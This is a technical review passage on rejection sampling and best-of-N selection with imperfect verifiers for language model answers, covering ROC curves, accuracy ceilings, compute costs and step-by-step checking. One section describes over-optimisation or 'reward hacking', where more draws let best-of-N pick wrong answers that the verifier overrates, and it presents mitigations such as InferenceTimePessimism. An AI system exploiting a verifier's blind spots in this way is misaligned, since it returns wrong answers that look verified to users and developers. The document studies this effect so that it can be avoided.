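| Very strict | 0.006 | 0.058 | 0.139 | 0.896 | 61 |

With a cap of 10 or 25 draws, the moderate threshold succeeds more often than the strict one, despite its lower precision. With a single draw, every threshold does worse than using no verifier, because rejecting a correct answer leaves nothing to return. Iyengar found this effect in stored runs of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, where a language model judged each patch. With one attempt per task, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of tasks solved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

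Abstaining is sometimes better than returning a wrong answer. At the moderate threshold, 83.7% of the answers the system returns for this question are correct, whatever the cap. A user who can pass unanswered questions to a person may care more about this figure than about 0.763.

### Coverage and selection

Many studies of repeated sampling report coverage, the probability that at least one of N draws is correct. For a single question, it equals 1−(1−π)^N, which is 0.972 for the running example with N = 10. Coverage is the success rate of a system that always picks a correct answer when there is one. At the moderate threshold, rejection sampling returns a wrong answer in 14.8% of runs and nothing in 8.9%, although all ten draws would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

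*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the generation-verification gap as coverage minus the success rate, here 0.972 − 0.763 = 0.209. Another review, *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), recommends measuring coverage, the accuracy of the returned answer and the conditional selection accuracy separately. The last of these is the probability of returning a correct answer when at least one exists. For the moderate threshold with abstention, the three are:

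| N | Coverage | Conditional selection accuracy | Returned-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 0.832 | 0.706 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 0.972 | 0.785 | 0.763 |
| 25 | over 0.999 | 0.835 | 0.835 |

Conditional selection accuracy rises from T to A as the cap N grows, even though the verifier stays the same. Unlike precision on a single question, it therefore depends on the cap as well as the verifier. As N grows, coverage approaches 1 for any generator that has any chance of being right, but the accuracy of returned answers levels off at A.

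The gap between coverage and the accuracy of selected answers can be large. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) compared coverage with majority voting, which returns the most common answer, and with two methods that use a reward model. More samples raised coverage partly through problems on which correct answers are rare, sometimes 1% of samples or fewer, and majority voting gains nothing from such rare answers. Using that paper's samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Iyengar found that majority voting stayed near 43% while coverage reached 98%. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 to 16 samples widened the gap on a hard test set from 22 to 31 percentage points. With 16 samples, coverage was 69% and the accuracy of the selected answers was 38%.

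Voting depends on the model's most common answer being correct, but even an imperfect verifier can select a correct answer when the most common one is wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues instead that any system without a sound verifier has the same limitation as voting. Suppose that 40% of draws in the running example give the same wrong answer. With enough draws, voting will return that answer. Rejection sampling at the moderate threshold will still return a correct answer 84% of the time if the verifier accepts only 5% of wrong answers overall. On difficult MATH problems, Sunkaraneni and colleagues' selector clearly outperformed majority voting. It reached 71.2%, where a single answer scored 48.8% and coverage was 75.0%.

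The gap between how often a correct patch is generated and how often one is selected can also be small. In the main experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, solved 67.0% of tasks with one attempt. Eight attempts included a correct patch for 79.0% of tasks, and the selector chose a correct patch for 76.4%. For 89% of the tasks the system still failed, none of the eight patches was correct, so a better selector could not have helped. Doubling the attempts to 16 raised the share of tasks with a correct patch only to 79.2%.

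## How does accuracy change as the threshold is raised?

In the running example, accuracy rises from 0.30 without a verifier to 0.896 at the strict threshold. Most of that gain comes from the lenient threshold, which adds 36 percentage points for 1.44 extra draws on average, while going from moderate to strict adds only 6 points for more than 10 extra draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a single question, the relation between accuracy and cost depends only on π and the shape of the verifier's ROC curve, so two verifiers with the same curve perform equally well, however they produce their scores.

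### The slope of accuracy against cost

Each threshold has a point (F, T) on the ROC curve, and this point fixes the cost C and the accuracy A. The relation is simplest where the ROC curve is straight. There, T = mF + b, where m is the slope of the segment and b is the height at which the segment would meet the vertical axis (F = 0) if extended to the left. Substituting this into 1/C = πT + (1−π)F and A = CπT, and eliminating F, gives

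A = πm/(πm + 1−π) + C · π(1−π)b/(πm + 1−π).

On a straight segment, every extra draw therefore adds the same amount of accuracy. Where the ROC curve bends, its tangent takes the place of the segment. Then m is the derivative T′(F) and b is T − F·T′(F), which gives Proposition 1 of Dorner and colleagues:

dA/dC = π(1−π)(T − F·T′(F)) / (1−π + πT′(F)).

For the running example, the formula gives:

| Change of threshold | ROC slope m | Height b | Accuracy gained per extra draw |
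|---|---|---|---|
| None to lenient | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.249 |
| Lenient to moderate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.081 |
| Moderate to strict | 10 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Strict to very strict | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The denominator is always positive, so accuracy rises with compute where b is positive and falls where b is negative. If the ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, every tangent lies on or above the curve. The curve's height at F = 0 is at least 0, so b, the tangent's height there, cannot be negative. A stricter threshold therefore never lowers accuracy when the ROC curve is concave.

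Concavity also implies diminishing returns. As the threshold rises, m grows and b shrinks, and both changes reduce the gain per extra draw.

### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) explains that an ROC curve is concave exactly when the probability that an answer is correct never falls as its score rises. A verifier violates this condition if it gives its highest scores to some persuasive kind of wrong answer.

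Suppose the very strict threshold in the running example accepted 35 wrong answers instead of 7, along with the same 60 correct ones. Accuracy would fall from 0.896 at the strict threshold to 60/95 = 0.632 at the very strict one. This is lower than the 0.659 reached at the lenient threshold, even though the program would make 105 draws on average instead of 2.44. The ROC curve would not be concave, because its slope would be 4 next to the origin and 36 on the next segment.

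Accuracy depends on T/F, the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (F, T) on the ROC curve. Raising the threshold lowers accuracy only if this line becomes less steep. A dent in the curve too small to do this only slows the gains. Measured ROC curves are usually not concave, and some of their dents are noise from a limited number of answers.

A developer with labelled answers can repair a real dent in the ROC curve, for example by merging neighbouring scores when the higher score has the smaller share of correct answers. This replaces the curve with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. In the modified example, merging removes the very strict threshold and keeps the ceiling at 0.896.

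Reordering the scores can work better than merging them. Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, prove that a score's ROC curve is concave exactly when no other rule based on that score has a higher T than a threshold does at the same F. They also show how to construct the best curve from one that is not concave. In the modified example, 540 correct answers and 35 wrong ones score between the strict and very strict thresholds. A program that accepted only those answers would be right 93.9% of the time and need 17.4 draws on average. Reordering helps only if answers in the same score range are also reliable on new questions.

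Accuracy can also fall if the scores of wrong answers are more spread out than those of correct ones. Suppose that scores follow normal distributions, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for wrong ones. With π = 0.3, the results are:

| Threshold | T | F | Mean draws | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.252 | 2.33 | 0.588 |
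| 2 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 4.68 | 0.701 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.023 | 15.7 | 0.749 |
| 4 | 0.0228 | 0.0038 | 105 | 0.718 |
| 5 | 0.00135 | 0.00043 | 1,418 | 0.574 |
| 6 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 31,574 | 0.300 |

A moderate threshold improves accuracy because correct answers score higher on average than wrong ones. But the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, so a larger share of them are very high. At a threshold of 6, the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and above 6 the accepted answers are less accurate than unchecked ones.

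In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) analyze this effect for best-of-N, which depends on the same extreme scores. They used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance. This suggests that the reversal could be common in practice but doesn't prove it, because a few very low scores also increase the variance and do no harm.

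### The first gains

A program that accepts every answer is at the top-right corner of the ROC curve, where F = T = C = 1. Setting F = T = 1 in Proposition 1 gives the rate at which accuracy starts to rise:

π(1−π)(1 − T′(1)) / (1−π + πT′(1)).

If the lowest-scoring answers are all wrong, the curve is flat at this corner, so T′(1) = 0. The rate is then π, because each rejected answer requires one extra draw and the replacement is correct with probability π. If the lowest-scoring answers are correct as often as any others, T′(1) = 1 and accuracy does not rise.

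In the running example, accuracy at first rises by 24.9 percentage points per extra draw. This is close to the maximum of 30 because only 300 of the 5,900 answers rejected by the lenient threshold, out of 10,000, are correct. On a question with π = 0.05, even a perfect verifier raises accuracy by only 5 percentage points per extra draw.

Accuracy never exceeds Cπ at any threshold, because A = CπT and T is at most 1. Verifiers that reject only obvious mistakes keep T close to 1, so their accuracy stays close to this limit. Early results can therefore look almost the same for a good verifier and a mediocre one.

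### The ceiling

At the strict end, accuracy depends on the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, T′(0). This slope is the value that T/F approaches as the threshold rises. If the curve passes through the origin, accuracy approaches

T′(0)π / (T′(0)π + 1−π)

as the mean number of draws grows without limit. Dorner and colleagues prove this as Proposition 2. In the running example, T′(0) = 20 and the ceiling is 6/6.7 = 0.896. The program reaches it at the strict threshold, because the curve is straight from there to the origin. With the same ROC curve, the ceiling would be 0.51 at π = 0.05 and 0.994 at π = 0.9.

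The ceiling on accuracy is 1 if some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer. The curve then meets the vertical axis at a height T(0) above 0, and some threshold accepts only correct answers. Sampling at that threshold takes a finite number of draws on average, 1/(πT(0)).

A few wrong answers can determine which of these cases applies. If the 7 wrong answers that pass the very strict threshold in the running example had scored lower, the program could reach an accuracy of 1 with 167 draws on average. The accuracy ceiling of a pass-or-fail test suite is its precision, and Stroebl and colleagues measured this ceiling on coding problems.

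### Coarse scores and mixed thresholds

A language model asked for a grade tends to return only a few distinct values, so only a few thresholds give different results. Whole-number grades from 0 to 10 allow at most 11 such thresholds, while averaging five of these grades allows up to 51.

A program can reach an average number of draws between those of two thresholds by choosing randomly between them for each draw. In the running example, the lenient threshold requires 2.44 draws per question on average and the moderate one 4.65. Suppose the operator has enough compute for an average of three. If the program uses the lenient threshold for each draw with probability 0.607 and the moderate one otherwise, it accepts a third of draws and so needs three on average. Its accuracy is 0.704, which lies on the straight line between the two thresholds in a plot of accuracy against average number of draws.

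Choosing one threshold at random for each question, instead of for each draw, gives results on the same line. The probability must be different, because questions assigned the moderate threshold use more draws. To average three draws, the program would have to assign the lenient threshold to about 75% of questions.

Dorner and colleagues show that mixing neighbouring thresholds is equivalent to adding a random number to every score, small enough that it only breaks ties. With this change, their theory also covers coarse scores. The resulting ROC curve joins the measured points with straight lines, as in scikit-learn's ROC plots.

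Breaking ties at random adds no information about which answers are correct, so if a judge gives its top grade to 600 correct answers and 70 wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed 0.896. If a finer score gave a still higher grade to 300 of those correct answers and only 10 of the wrong ones, accuracy could reach 0.968 with 32 draws. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scales, repeated evaluation and splitting the judgement into separate criteria each improve a model's verification.

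Repeating a check helps less if the verifier makes the same mistakes each time. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability of passing a check. Suppose the verifier checks each answer twice at the moderate threshold and requires two passes. If every wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing each time and every correct one has a 60% chance, the share of wrong answers accepted (F) falls from 0.05 to 0.0025 and the share of correct answers accepted (T) falls from 0.6 to 0.36, so T/F rises from 12 to 144. If instead the same answers pass both times, T/F stays at 12.

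### Why early results do not predict later ones

Suppose a developer has measured accuracy in the running example at every threshold up to the moderate one, which takes 4.65 draws on average. Each pair of accuracy A and average number of draws C determines one point on the ROC curve, since T = A/(πC) and F = (1−A)/((1−π)C). The developer therefore knows the curve from (1, 1) to (0.05, 0.6), but not from there to the origin.

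The developer knows that 1,800 correct answers and 350 wrong ones score above the moderate threshold, but not how they rank against each other. If all the correct answers outscore the wrong ones, raising the threshold can remove the wrong ones first, and accuracy reaches 1 at 5.56 draws. If all the wrong answers outscore the correct ones, accuracy falls as the threshold rises and reaches 0 at 28.6 draws. Both orders are consistent with every measurement so far. Dorner and colleagues prove in Proposition 3 that, in general, results up to any given number of draws are consistent with a later accuracy of either 0 or 1, provided that a higher number of draws is possible and the accuracy so far is above 0.

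If the curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as the threshold is raised further, and it cannot rise faster per draw than it did over the last measured segment. The lowest concave continuation is a straight line from (0.05, 0.6) to the origin, which keeps T/F at 12 and accuracy at 0.837. The highest extends the last measured segment, with its slope of 2, to the vertical axis at T = 0.5. Accuracy then rises by 0.081 per draw and reaches 1 at 6.67 draws. A continuation that reaches an accuracy of 1 is possible whenever accuracy was still rising at the last measurement.

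The table compares the actual running example with these two continuations and with the order in which the wrong answers come out on top:

| Mean draws | Wrong answers on top | Lowest concave curve | Running example | Highest concave curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2.44 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| 4.65 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| 5.5 | 0.808 | 0.837 | 0.842 | 0.906 |
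| 6.67 | 0.767 | 0.837 | 0.849 | 1 |
| 14.9 | 0.478 | 0.837 | 0.896 | 1 |
| 28.6 | 0 | 0.837 | 0.896 | 1 |

A trial with a strict threshold and a low cap on draws can be just as uninformative, because success within the first few draws depends almost entirely on T, while the ceiling depends on T/F. Iyengar proves that the success rate under a cap of N draws is at most N·F below that of a verifier with the same T and no false positives. At the strict threshold with a cap of 5, the running example succeeds 26.2% of the time, compared with 26.6% if F were 0. Without a cap, the figures are 89.6% and 100%.

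Proposition 3 concerns only what is possible, so a developer who has seen many similar verifiers may still have good reason to expect a typical curve. That expectation relies on knowledge of the other verifiers, because the early measurements do not constrain the later ones enough to justify it.

### Experiments on single questions

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on questions from GSM8K, using small Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and models from the same families as verifiers. To find questions with room for improvement, they ran Qwen3-1.7B on the whole test set and took the first questions it got wrong. For each question they drew 1,000 answers at temperature 1, with five worked examples in the prompt. They gave the verifier the generator's reasoning as well as its final answer. Several of the single-question tests used one judgement per answer instead of the average of five.

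On one question, with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, every verifier's ROC curve was nearly flat at the top-right corner. As compute increased, accuracy at first rose along the same straight line for all of them. With more compute, the verifiers whose ROC curves were steeper near the origin reached higher accuracy. Comparing the verifiers only at low compute would not have revealed this difference.

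The accurate predictions for Llama-3.2-3B described earlier covered both Llama-3.2-3B itself and the larger Llama-4-17B-16E as verifiers. The smaller verifier's ROC curve was partly non-concave, so its accuracy was not guaranteed to rise with the threshold. The precision formula still applied because it does not require concavity.

The simulation makes the curves flat at the high-compute end, because its longest runs came from rejecting top-scoring answers at random. The experiments show that verifiers with similar early results can level off at different accuracies, but not whether a finer score would have raised accuracy further.

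### Measuring the strict end

A developer can measure T and F directly at the strict thresholds instead of extending an early trend. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) takes a similar approach to best-of-N for personalised text, using properties of each reward model measured on validation data to predict quality for up to 30 samples. The average error was 2.9% across 15 combinations of task and reward model. The method also fits one parameter for each task to the results of perfect selection, so it needs true quality scores as well as reward-model scores.

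For rejection sampling, the hard part is estimating a very small F, because false acceptances are rare. If a sample contains k of them, the standard error of F is about 1/√k of its value. A standard error of 20% therefore takes about 25 false acceptances, or 25/F labelled wrong answers:

| F | Labelled wrong answers | Total draws at π = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 710 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 | 3,570 |
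| 0.001 | 25,000 | 35,700 |

This precision is enough for many purposes. In the running example, a 20% error in F changes the estimated ceiling of 0.896 by about two percentage points.

Smaller samples can give badly wrong estimates of accuracy. A sample of 1,000 draws in the running example contains about 700 wrong answers. The very strict threshold accepts one wrong answer in 1,000, so about half of such samples would contain no false acceptances. From those samples, the developer would estimate an accuracy of 1 instead of 0.896.

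If a verifier accepts none of n wrong answers, we can conclude only that F is probably below 3/n. If F were equal to 3/n, this result would occur about 5% of the time. For n = 700 the limit is 0.0043, and with T = 0.02, accuracy could then be as low as 0.67. Ziegler and colleagues tested their story filter on 2,447 injurious completions, and it accepted two. Even with that many completions, the 95% confidence interval for F is wide, from about 0.01% to 0.3%.

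A developer who wants to estimate only accuracy needs to label just the accepted answers. Of 10,000 scored answers in the running example, about 670 pass the strict threshold and 67 pass the very strict one. Labelling them gives the accuracy to within about 2 percentage points at the strict threshold and 7 at the very strict one, with 95% confidence. This reduces the labelling, but the program must still generate and score all 10,000 answers.

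Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, find the same imbalance for best-of-N. They study how many answers it takes to measure accuracy to within ε for every number of samples up to K. A wrong answer that outscores everything else can noticeably lower accuracy at K samples even if it appears an average of only about 3ε times per K draws. Ruling out such an answer takes on the order of K/ε draws, or 2,048 for K = 64 and ε = 1/32. Fewer labels are needed, because only an answer that outscores every earlier one can change the result, and a series of 64 answers contains about five of these on average.

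They also warn against choosing a threshold from a measured curve and then trusting its measured accuracy, because the threshold that looks best often does so partly by chance. Confidence intervals that hold for all thresholds at once solve this problem, as does measuring accuracy at the chosen threshold again on new answers.

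## Does another way of using the same verifier do better?

The most common alternative to rejection sampling is best-of-N, which always draws N answers and returns the one the verifier scores highest. If the verifier can also score unfinished answers, a program can discard a low-scoring step and keep the steps before it.

### The accuracy of best-of-N

Best-of-N returns a wrong answer if one of its N draws is wrong and outscores the other N−1. Take a wrong answer whose score, used as a threshold, would give the point (F, T) on the ROC curve. Any other draw scores lower with probability

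ψ(F) = 1 − πT(F) − (1−π)F,

which is one minus the acceptance rate at that threshold. All the others score lower with probability ψ(F)^(N−1). For a randomly drawn wrong answer, F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each of the N draws is wrong with probability 1−π. Averaging over F gives Proposition 5 of Dorner and colleagues:

accuracy of best-of-N = 1 − (1−π) · N · ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF.

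The accuracy of rejection sampling depends on a single point of the verifier's ROC curve, while the accuracy of best-of-N depends on the whole curve. With a perfect verifier, the true positive rate T is 1 everywhere, and best-of-N accuracy equals coverage, the probability that at least one of the N samples is correct. This is 1 − (1−π)^N, where π is the probability that a single sample is correct.

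When N = 2, the verifier affects accuracy only through the area under its ROC curve, which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. Both draws are correct with probability π², and exactly one is correct with probability 2π(1−π), so the accuracy is π² + 2π(1−π) × area. In the running example the area is 0.8895, so the accuracy is 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.8895 = 0.464.

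For larger N, the straight segments of the running example turn the integral into a sum over score bands. Each term is the probability that the highest score falls in a band, multiplied by the share of answers in that band that are correct. For N = 5:

| Band containing the highest score | Probability | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold or above | 29.3% | 89.6% |
| Moderate to strict | 40.9% | 81.1% |
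| Lenient to moderate | 22.7% | 46.2% |
| Below lenient | 7.1% | 5.1% |

The sum is 0.702. Rejection sampling with the same average number of draws reaches 0.839, and it is ahead at every other number of draws as well:

| Draws (mean for rejection sampling, N for best-of-N) | Rejection sampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.464 |
| 3 | 0.704 | 0.573 |
| 5 | 0.839 | 0.702 |
| 10 | 0.868 | 0.820 |
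| 25 | 0.896 | 0.880 |
| 100 | 0.896 | 0.895 |

Best-of-N needs 12 draws to match the accuracy that the moderate threshold reaches with an average of 4.65.

Dorner and colleagues prove in Proposition 6 that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same expected number of draws if the ROC curve is concave. Their Theorem 1 shows that any advantage eventually disappears, because best-of-N approaches the same ceiling, 0.896 in the running example. As with rejection sampling, accuracy at small N is not a reliable guide to this limit, because for any best-of-N curve that levels off below 1, another verifier could give almost the same accuracy up to a chosen N and still reach 1 in the limit.

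### Why stopping early helps

Best-of-N always draws N answers, even if it finds a good one early or none at all. In the running example, 29% of batches of five contain two or more answers above the moderate threshold, although the program can return only one. Another 30% contain none, and the answer returned from those batches is correct only 36% of the time. Rejection sampling stops at the first answer above the threshold, so the draws it saves on some runs can go to runs that haven't yet produced one.

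With a perfect verifier, π = 0.3 and two draws, best-of-N is right 51% of the time. The second draw is wasted in the 30% of runs where the first is already correct. Rejection sampling stops at the first correct draw and reaches 60% with an average of two draws.

The proof of Proposition 6 treats best-of-N as rejection sampling with a threshold that varies at random, because a draw wins only if it beats the best of the other N−1. A draw passes this threshold with probability 1/N on average, which is also the acceptance rate of rejection sampling with a mean of N draws. Rejection sampling has accuracy NπT, and the formula for best-of-N is the same but with T averaged over the varying threshold. If the ROC curve is concave, T rises more slowly as the acceptance rate increases, so by Jensen's inequality, variation in the threshold lowers the average of T. In the running example with N = 5, the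 fixed threshold accepts 55.9% of correct answers, while the varying one accepts 46.8% on average.

Without concavity, the ranking can reverse. Suppose a verifier separates correct from wrong answers perfectly, except that one draw in a thousand is a wrong answer that outscores everything else. A threshold strict enough to require 1,000 draws on average would accept only those wrong answers, so its accuracy would be 0. Best-of-N with 1,000 draws would be right whenever the batch contains no such answer, which happens 37% of the time. A lower threshold would avoid the problem.

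### Distance from the generator's distribution

Both methods change how often each possible answer appears. A common measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) over answers x drawn from the new distribution q, where p is the generator's distribution. Developers often want the divergence to be small because a model that stays close to the original is more likely to keep its other abilities.

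For rejection sampling with a single threshold, every accepted answer becomes 1/s times as likely, so the divergence is exactly log(1/s) = log C. For best-of-N, log N − (N−1)/N is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers give it as the divergence itself. Their counterexample to equality is a generator with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N can at most double the probability of the better output, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

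The formula is accurate when repeated answers are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, and no two answers have the same score, the error is at most 2N(N−1)δ. Long texts usually meet the first condition, but a coarse score violates the second because it produces many ties.

At the same number of draws, rejection sampling moves further from the generator. With five draws, the divergence is up to 1.61 for rejection sampling and up to 0.81 for best-of-N. Comparing the methods at similar accuracy gives a different picture:

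| Method | Draws | Accuracy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient threshold | 2.44 | 0.659 | 0.89 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.649 | at most 0.64 |
| Moderate threshold | 4.65 | 0.837 | 1.54 |
| Best-of-12 | 12 | 0.839 | at most 1.57 |
| Strict threshold | 14.9 | 0.896 | 2.70 |
| Best-of-40 | 40 | 0.890 | at most 2.71 |

For a small shift in the distribution, best-of-N improves accuracy more than rejection sampling does, but this difference disappears by the moderate threshold. The advantage of rejection sampling is therefore mainly that it uses less compute.

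Rejection sampling also tends to return a higher-ranked answer than best-of-N for the same average number of draws. Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-N answer outscores a new draw with probability at most N/(N+1), or 0.83 for N = 5. Rejection sampling with a mean of C draws returns a random answer from the top 1/C of scores, which outscores a new draw with probability 1 − 1/(2C), or 0.90 for C = 5.

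### Results on GSM8K and MATH500

Dorner and colleagues found that the integral formula closely predicted best-of-N accuracy on individual GSM8K questions. With Llama-3.2-3B as the generator, rejection sampling outperformed best-of-N at the same average number of draws for both verifiers they tried. One verifier had a partly non-concave ROC curve, so the advantage can survive small violations of the theorem's condition.

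They then compared the methods on the full GSM8K test set and on MATH500, a set of 500 harder math problems. Qwen3-1.7B generated the answers, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B served as verifiers, and rejection sampling had the same cap of 25 draws.

On both sets, rejection sampling was more accurate than best-of-N when the average number of draws was low, but best-of-N caught up as the number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave the same accuracy at first, and a noticeable gap opened later.

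Proposition 6 doesn't guarantee this agreement with the theory, because it covers one question at a time and a test set mixes questions with different values of π. The experiment also used one small generator and verifiers from the same model family, so it is weak evidence of how large the advantage would be in other settings.

### When best-of-N is the better choice

Comparing methods by their average number of draws leaves out the practical advantages of best-of-N, which uses a fixed number of draws, can run them in parallel and needs no threshold. Best-of-N compares answers only with each other, so it works even if nobody knows how likely an answer scored 0.8 is to be correct.

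Using the earlier GPU timings for parallel draws, generating eight answers together takes 7.5 minutes, and best-of-8 is right 79.0% of the time in the running example. Rejection sampling at the moderate threshold, in batches of four, is right 83.7% of the time and takes 7.7 minutes on average, but about 2% of runs take 24 minutes or longer. With enough GPUs to run every draw at once, best-of-12 would match the accuracy of the moderate threshold in roughly the time of a single draw.

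Dorner and colleagues ask whether a hybrid could combine the strengths of both methods. A simple hybrid draws up to N answers, stops at the first that passes a threshold, and returns the highest-scoring answer if none passes. With N = 10 and the moderate threshold, it is right 80.2% of the time, compared with 82.0% for full best-of-10, and uses 4.24 draws on average.

With the strict threshold, the hybrid reaches the same 82.0% accuracy as best-of-10 but averages 7.47 draws instead of ten. Stopping early doesn't lower accuracy here because, above that threshold, higher-scoring answers are no more likely to be correct. The hybrid never takes more than ten draws, so the operator still has a firm limit on compute.

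### When more draws make best-of-N worse

Drawing more answers also makes best-of-N more likely to pick one that the verifier overrates. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy over-optimisation or reward hacking. In the earlier example, the verifier is perfect except that one draw in a thousand is a wrong answer with the top score. Best-of-N is then right 98.1% of the time with 16 draws, 90% with 100 and 37% with 1,000. Rejection sampling is right 99.7% of the time if its threshold accepts all the correct answers along with the overrated wrong ones. It needs 3.3 draws on average, and a larger budget does not change its accuracy.

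Dorner and colleagues prove that when answers are either right or wrong and the ROC curve is concave, best-of-N never gets worse with more draws. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study a more general case, where answers vary in quality and all that is known about the verifier is its mean squared error, ε², on the generator's answers. They measure regret, or how far the expected quality of the returned answer falls below that of an answer drawn from a better target distribution.

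Their bounds also depend on how well the generator covers the target. The coverage coefficient K is the average, over answers from the target, of the target's probability divided by the generator's. (This is different from coverage in the sense of pass@N.) If the target is the generator's own distribution restricted to correct answers, K = 1/π. For quality between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-N is at most

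K/N + ε√N.

As N grows, the first term falls because the batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second rises because the batch is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With the best choice of N, the bound is proportional to ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a regret smaller than about ε√K, and best-of-N cannot match this linear dependence on ε in general. If ε falls by a factor of 1,000, the guarantee for best-of-N improves by a factor of 100, while the best possible guarantee improves by a factor of 1,000.

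Best-of-N reaches the better rate if no answer is more than a fixed number of times as likely under the target as under the generator. The generator's distribution restricted to correct answers meets this condition, since it multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same 1/π. For a single right-or-wrong question, a well-chosen N therefore comes close to the best guarantee. But N is hard to choose, because the point at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the question and on errors the user cannot see.

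Huang and colleagues propose a form of rejection sampling, InferenceTimePessimism, that separates the compute budget from the degree of trust in the verifier. For each question it works as follows:

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Set a cutoff λ so that the average amount by which scores exceed λ, counting lower scores as zero, equals a chosen number β.
3. Draw new answers one at a time. Accept an answer with score r with probability (r−λ)/(R−λ), where R is the highest possible score, and never accept one that scores below λ.
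4. If none of N new answers is accepted, return one more draw unchecked.

A larger β lowers the cutoff and keeps the output closer to the generator's usual answers. Acceptance rises gradually with the score, so a rare answer with an inflated score gains only a limited advantage. With a suitable β, the regret is guaranteed to be of order ε√K, however large N becomes.

In GSM8K experiments with the OASST reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The accuracy of InferenceTimePessimism levelled off instead of falling. The method still needs tuning, because the ideal β depends on ε and K, which the user usually does not know.

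Mukherjee and colleagues treat K as a limit that the output must stay within. Plain rejection sampling, which they call "accept-if-correct", has a coverage coefficient of exactly C, so it exceeds any limit below its mean number of draws, which is 4.65 at the moderate threshold. They propose a variant that stays within the limit by sometimes accepting an answer that the verifier rejected.

Such a limit lowers accuracy even when the verifier is perfect. With a limit of 2 and π = 0.3, the best achievable accuracy is 0.3 + √(0.3 × 0.7 × (2−1)) = 0.758. The variant reaches 0.581 with the moderate threshold, using 2.9 draws on average. As the limit loosens, the gap between the variant's accuracy and the best achievable accuracy first grows, because the ideal distribution improves faster than the one an imperfect verifier produces. The gap may then shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and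 it finally stops changing.

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude from their analysis and from experiments with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models that methods built to respect the limit suit tight limits, while best-of-N suits loose ones. This is consistent with Proposition 6, which compares the methods at equal compute with no limit on how far the output may move. Someone who only wants a correct answer to a mathematics problem has little reason to impose such a limit. A limit makes more sense if the verifier is unreliable on unusual answers, or if the output must keep qualities that the verifier does not score.

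### Checking partial answers

All the methods so far discard whole answers, which is wasteful when an answer has many steps and one mistake makes it wrong. Suppose an answer has ten steps, and each is correct with probability 0.7 regardless of the earlier steps. The whole answer is then correct with probability 0.7^10 ≈ 0.028. Even with a perfect verifier, rejection sampling needs an average of 35.4 complete answers, or 354 steps, to find a correct one.

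The program generates far fewer steps when the verifier can judge each step as it appears rather than only the finished answer. If each step has a 0.7 chance of being correct and the program redraws only the faulty ones, each step takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 attempts on average, so a ten-step answer takes 14.3. If the program instead starts again from the beginning at the first faulty step, it generates 115 steps on average.

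*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes this difference in general terms. The compute needed for whole-answer rejection depends on the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any complete answer, here 35.4. The compute needed for step-by-step rejection depends on the largest such factor for a single step, here 1.43, multiplied by the number of steps. As answers get longer, the whole-answer factor can grow exponentially while the single-step factor stays constant.

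Step-by-step checking can also be more accurate than whole-answer checking when the verifier is imperfect. Suppose the step checker has the rates of the moderate threshold, T = 0.60 and F = 0.05. Each accepted step is sound 96.6% of the time, so all ten are sound 70% of the time, and reaching ten accepted steps takes generating 23. A whole-answer verifier with the same rates would give 26% accuracy and require generating 153 steps. Step-by-step checking becomes less accurate as answers get longer, and a hundred accepted steps would all be sound only 3% of the time.

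### Why redrawing steps changes the distribution

Restarting from the beginning after a faulty step samples from the same distribution as whole-answer rejection, but redrawing only the faulty step generally does not. The two methods give the same distribution in the ten-step example because every step is equally likely to be sound, whatever came before it.

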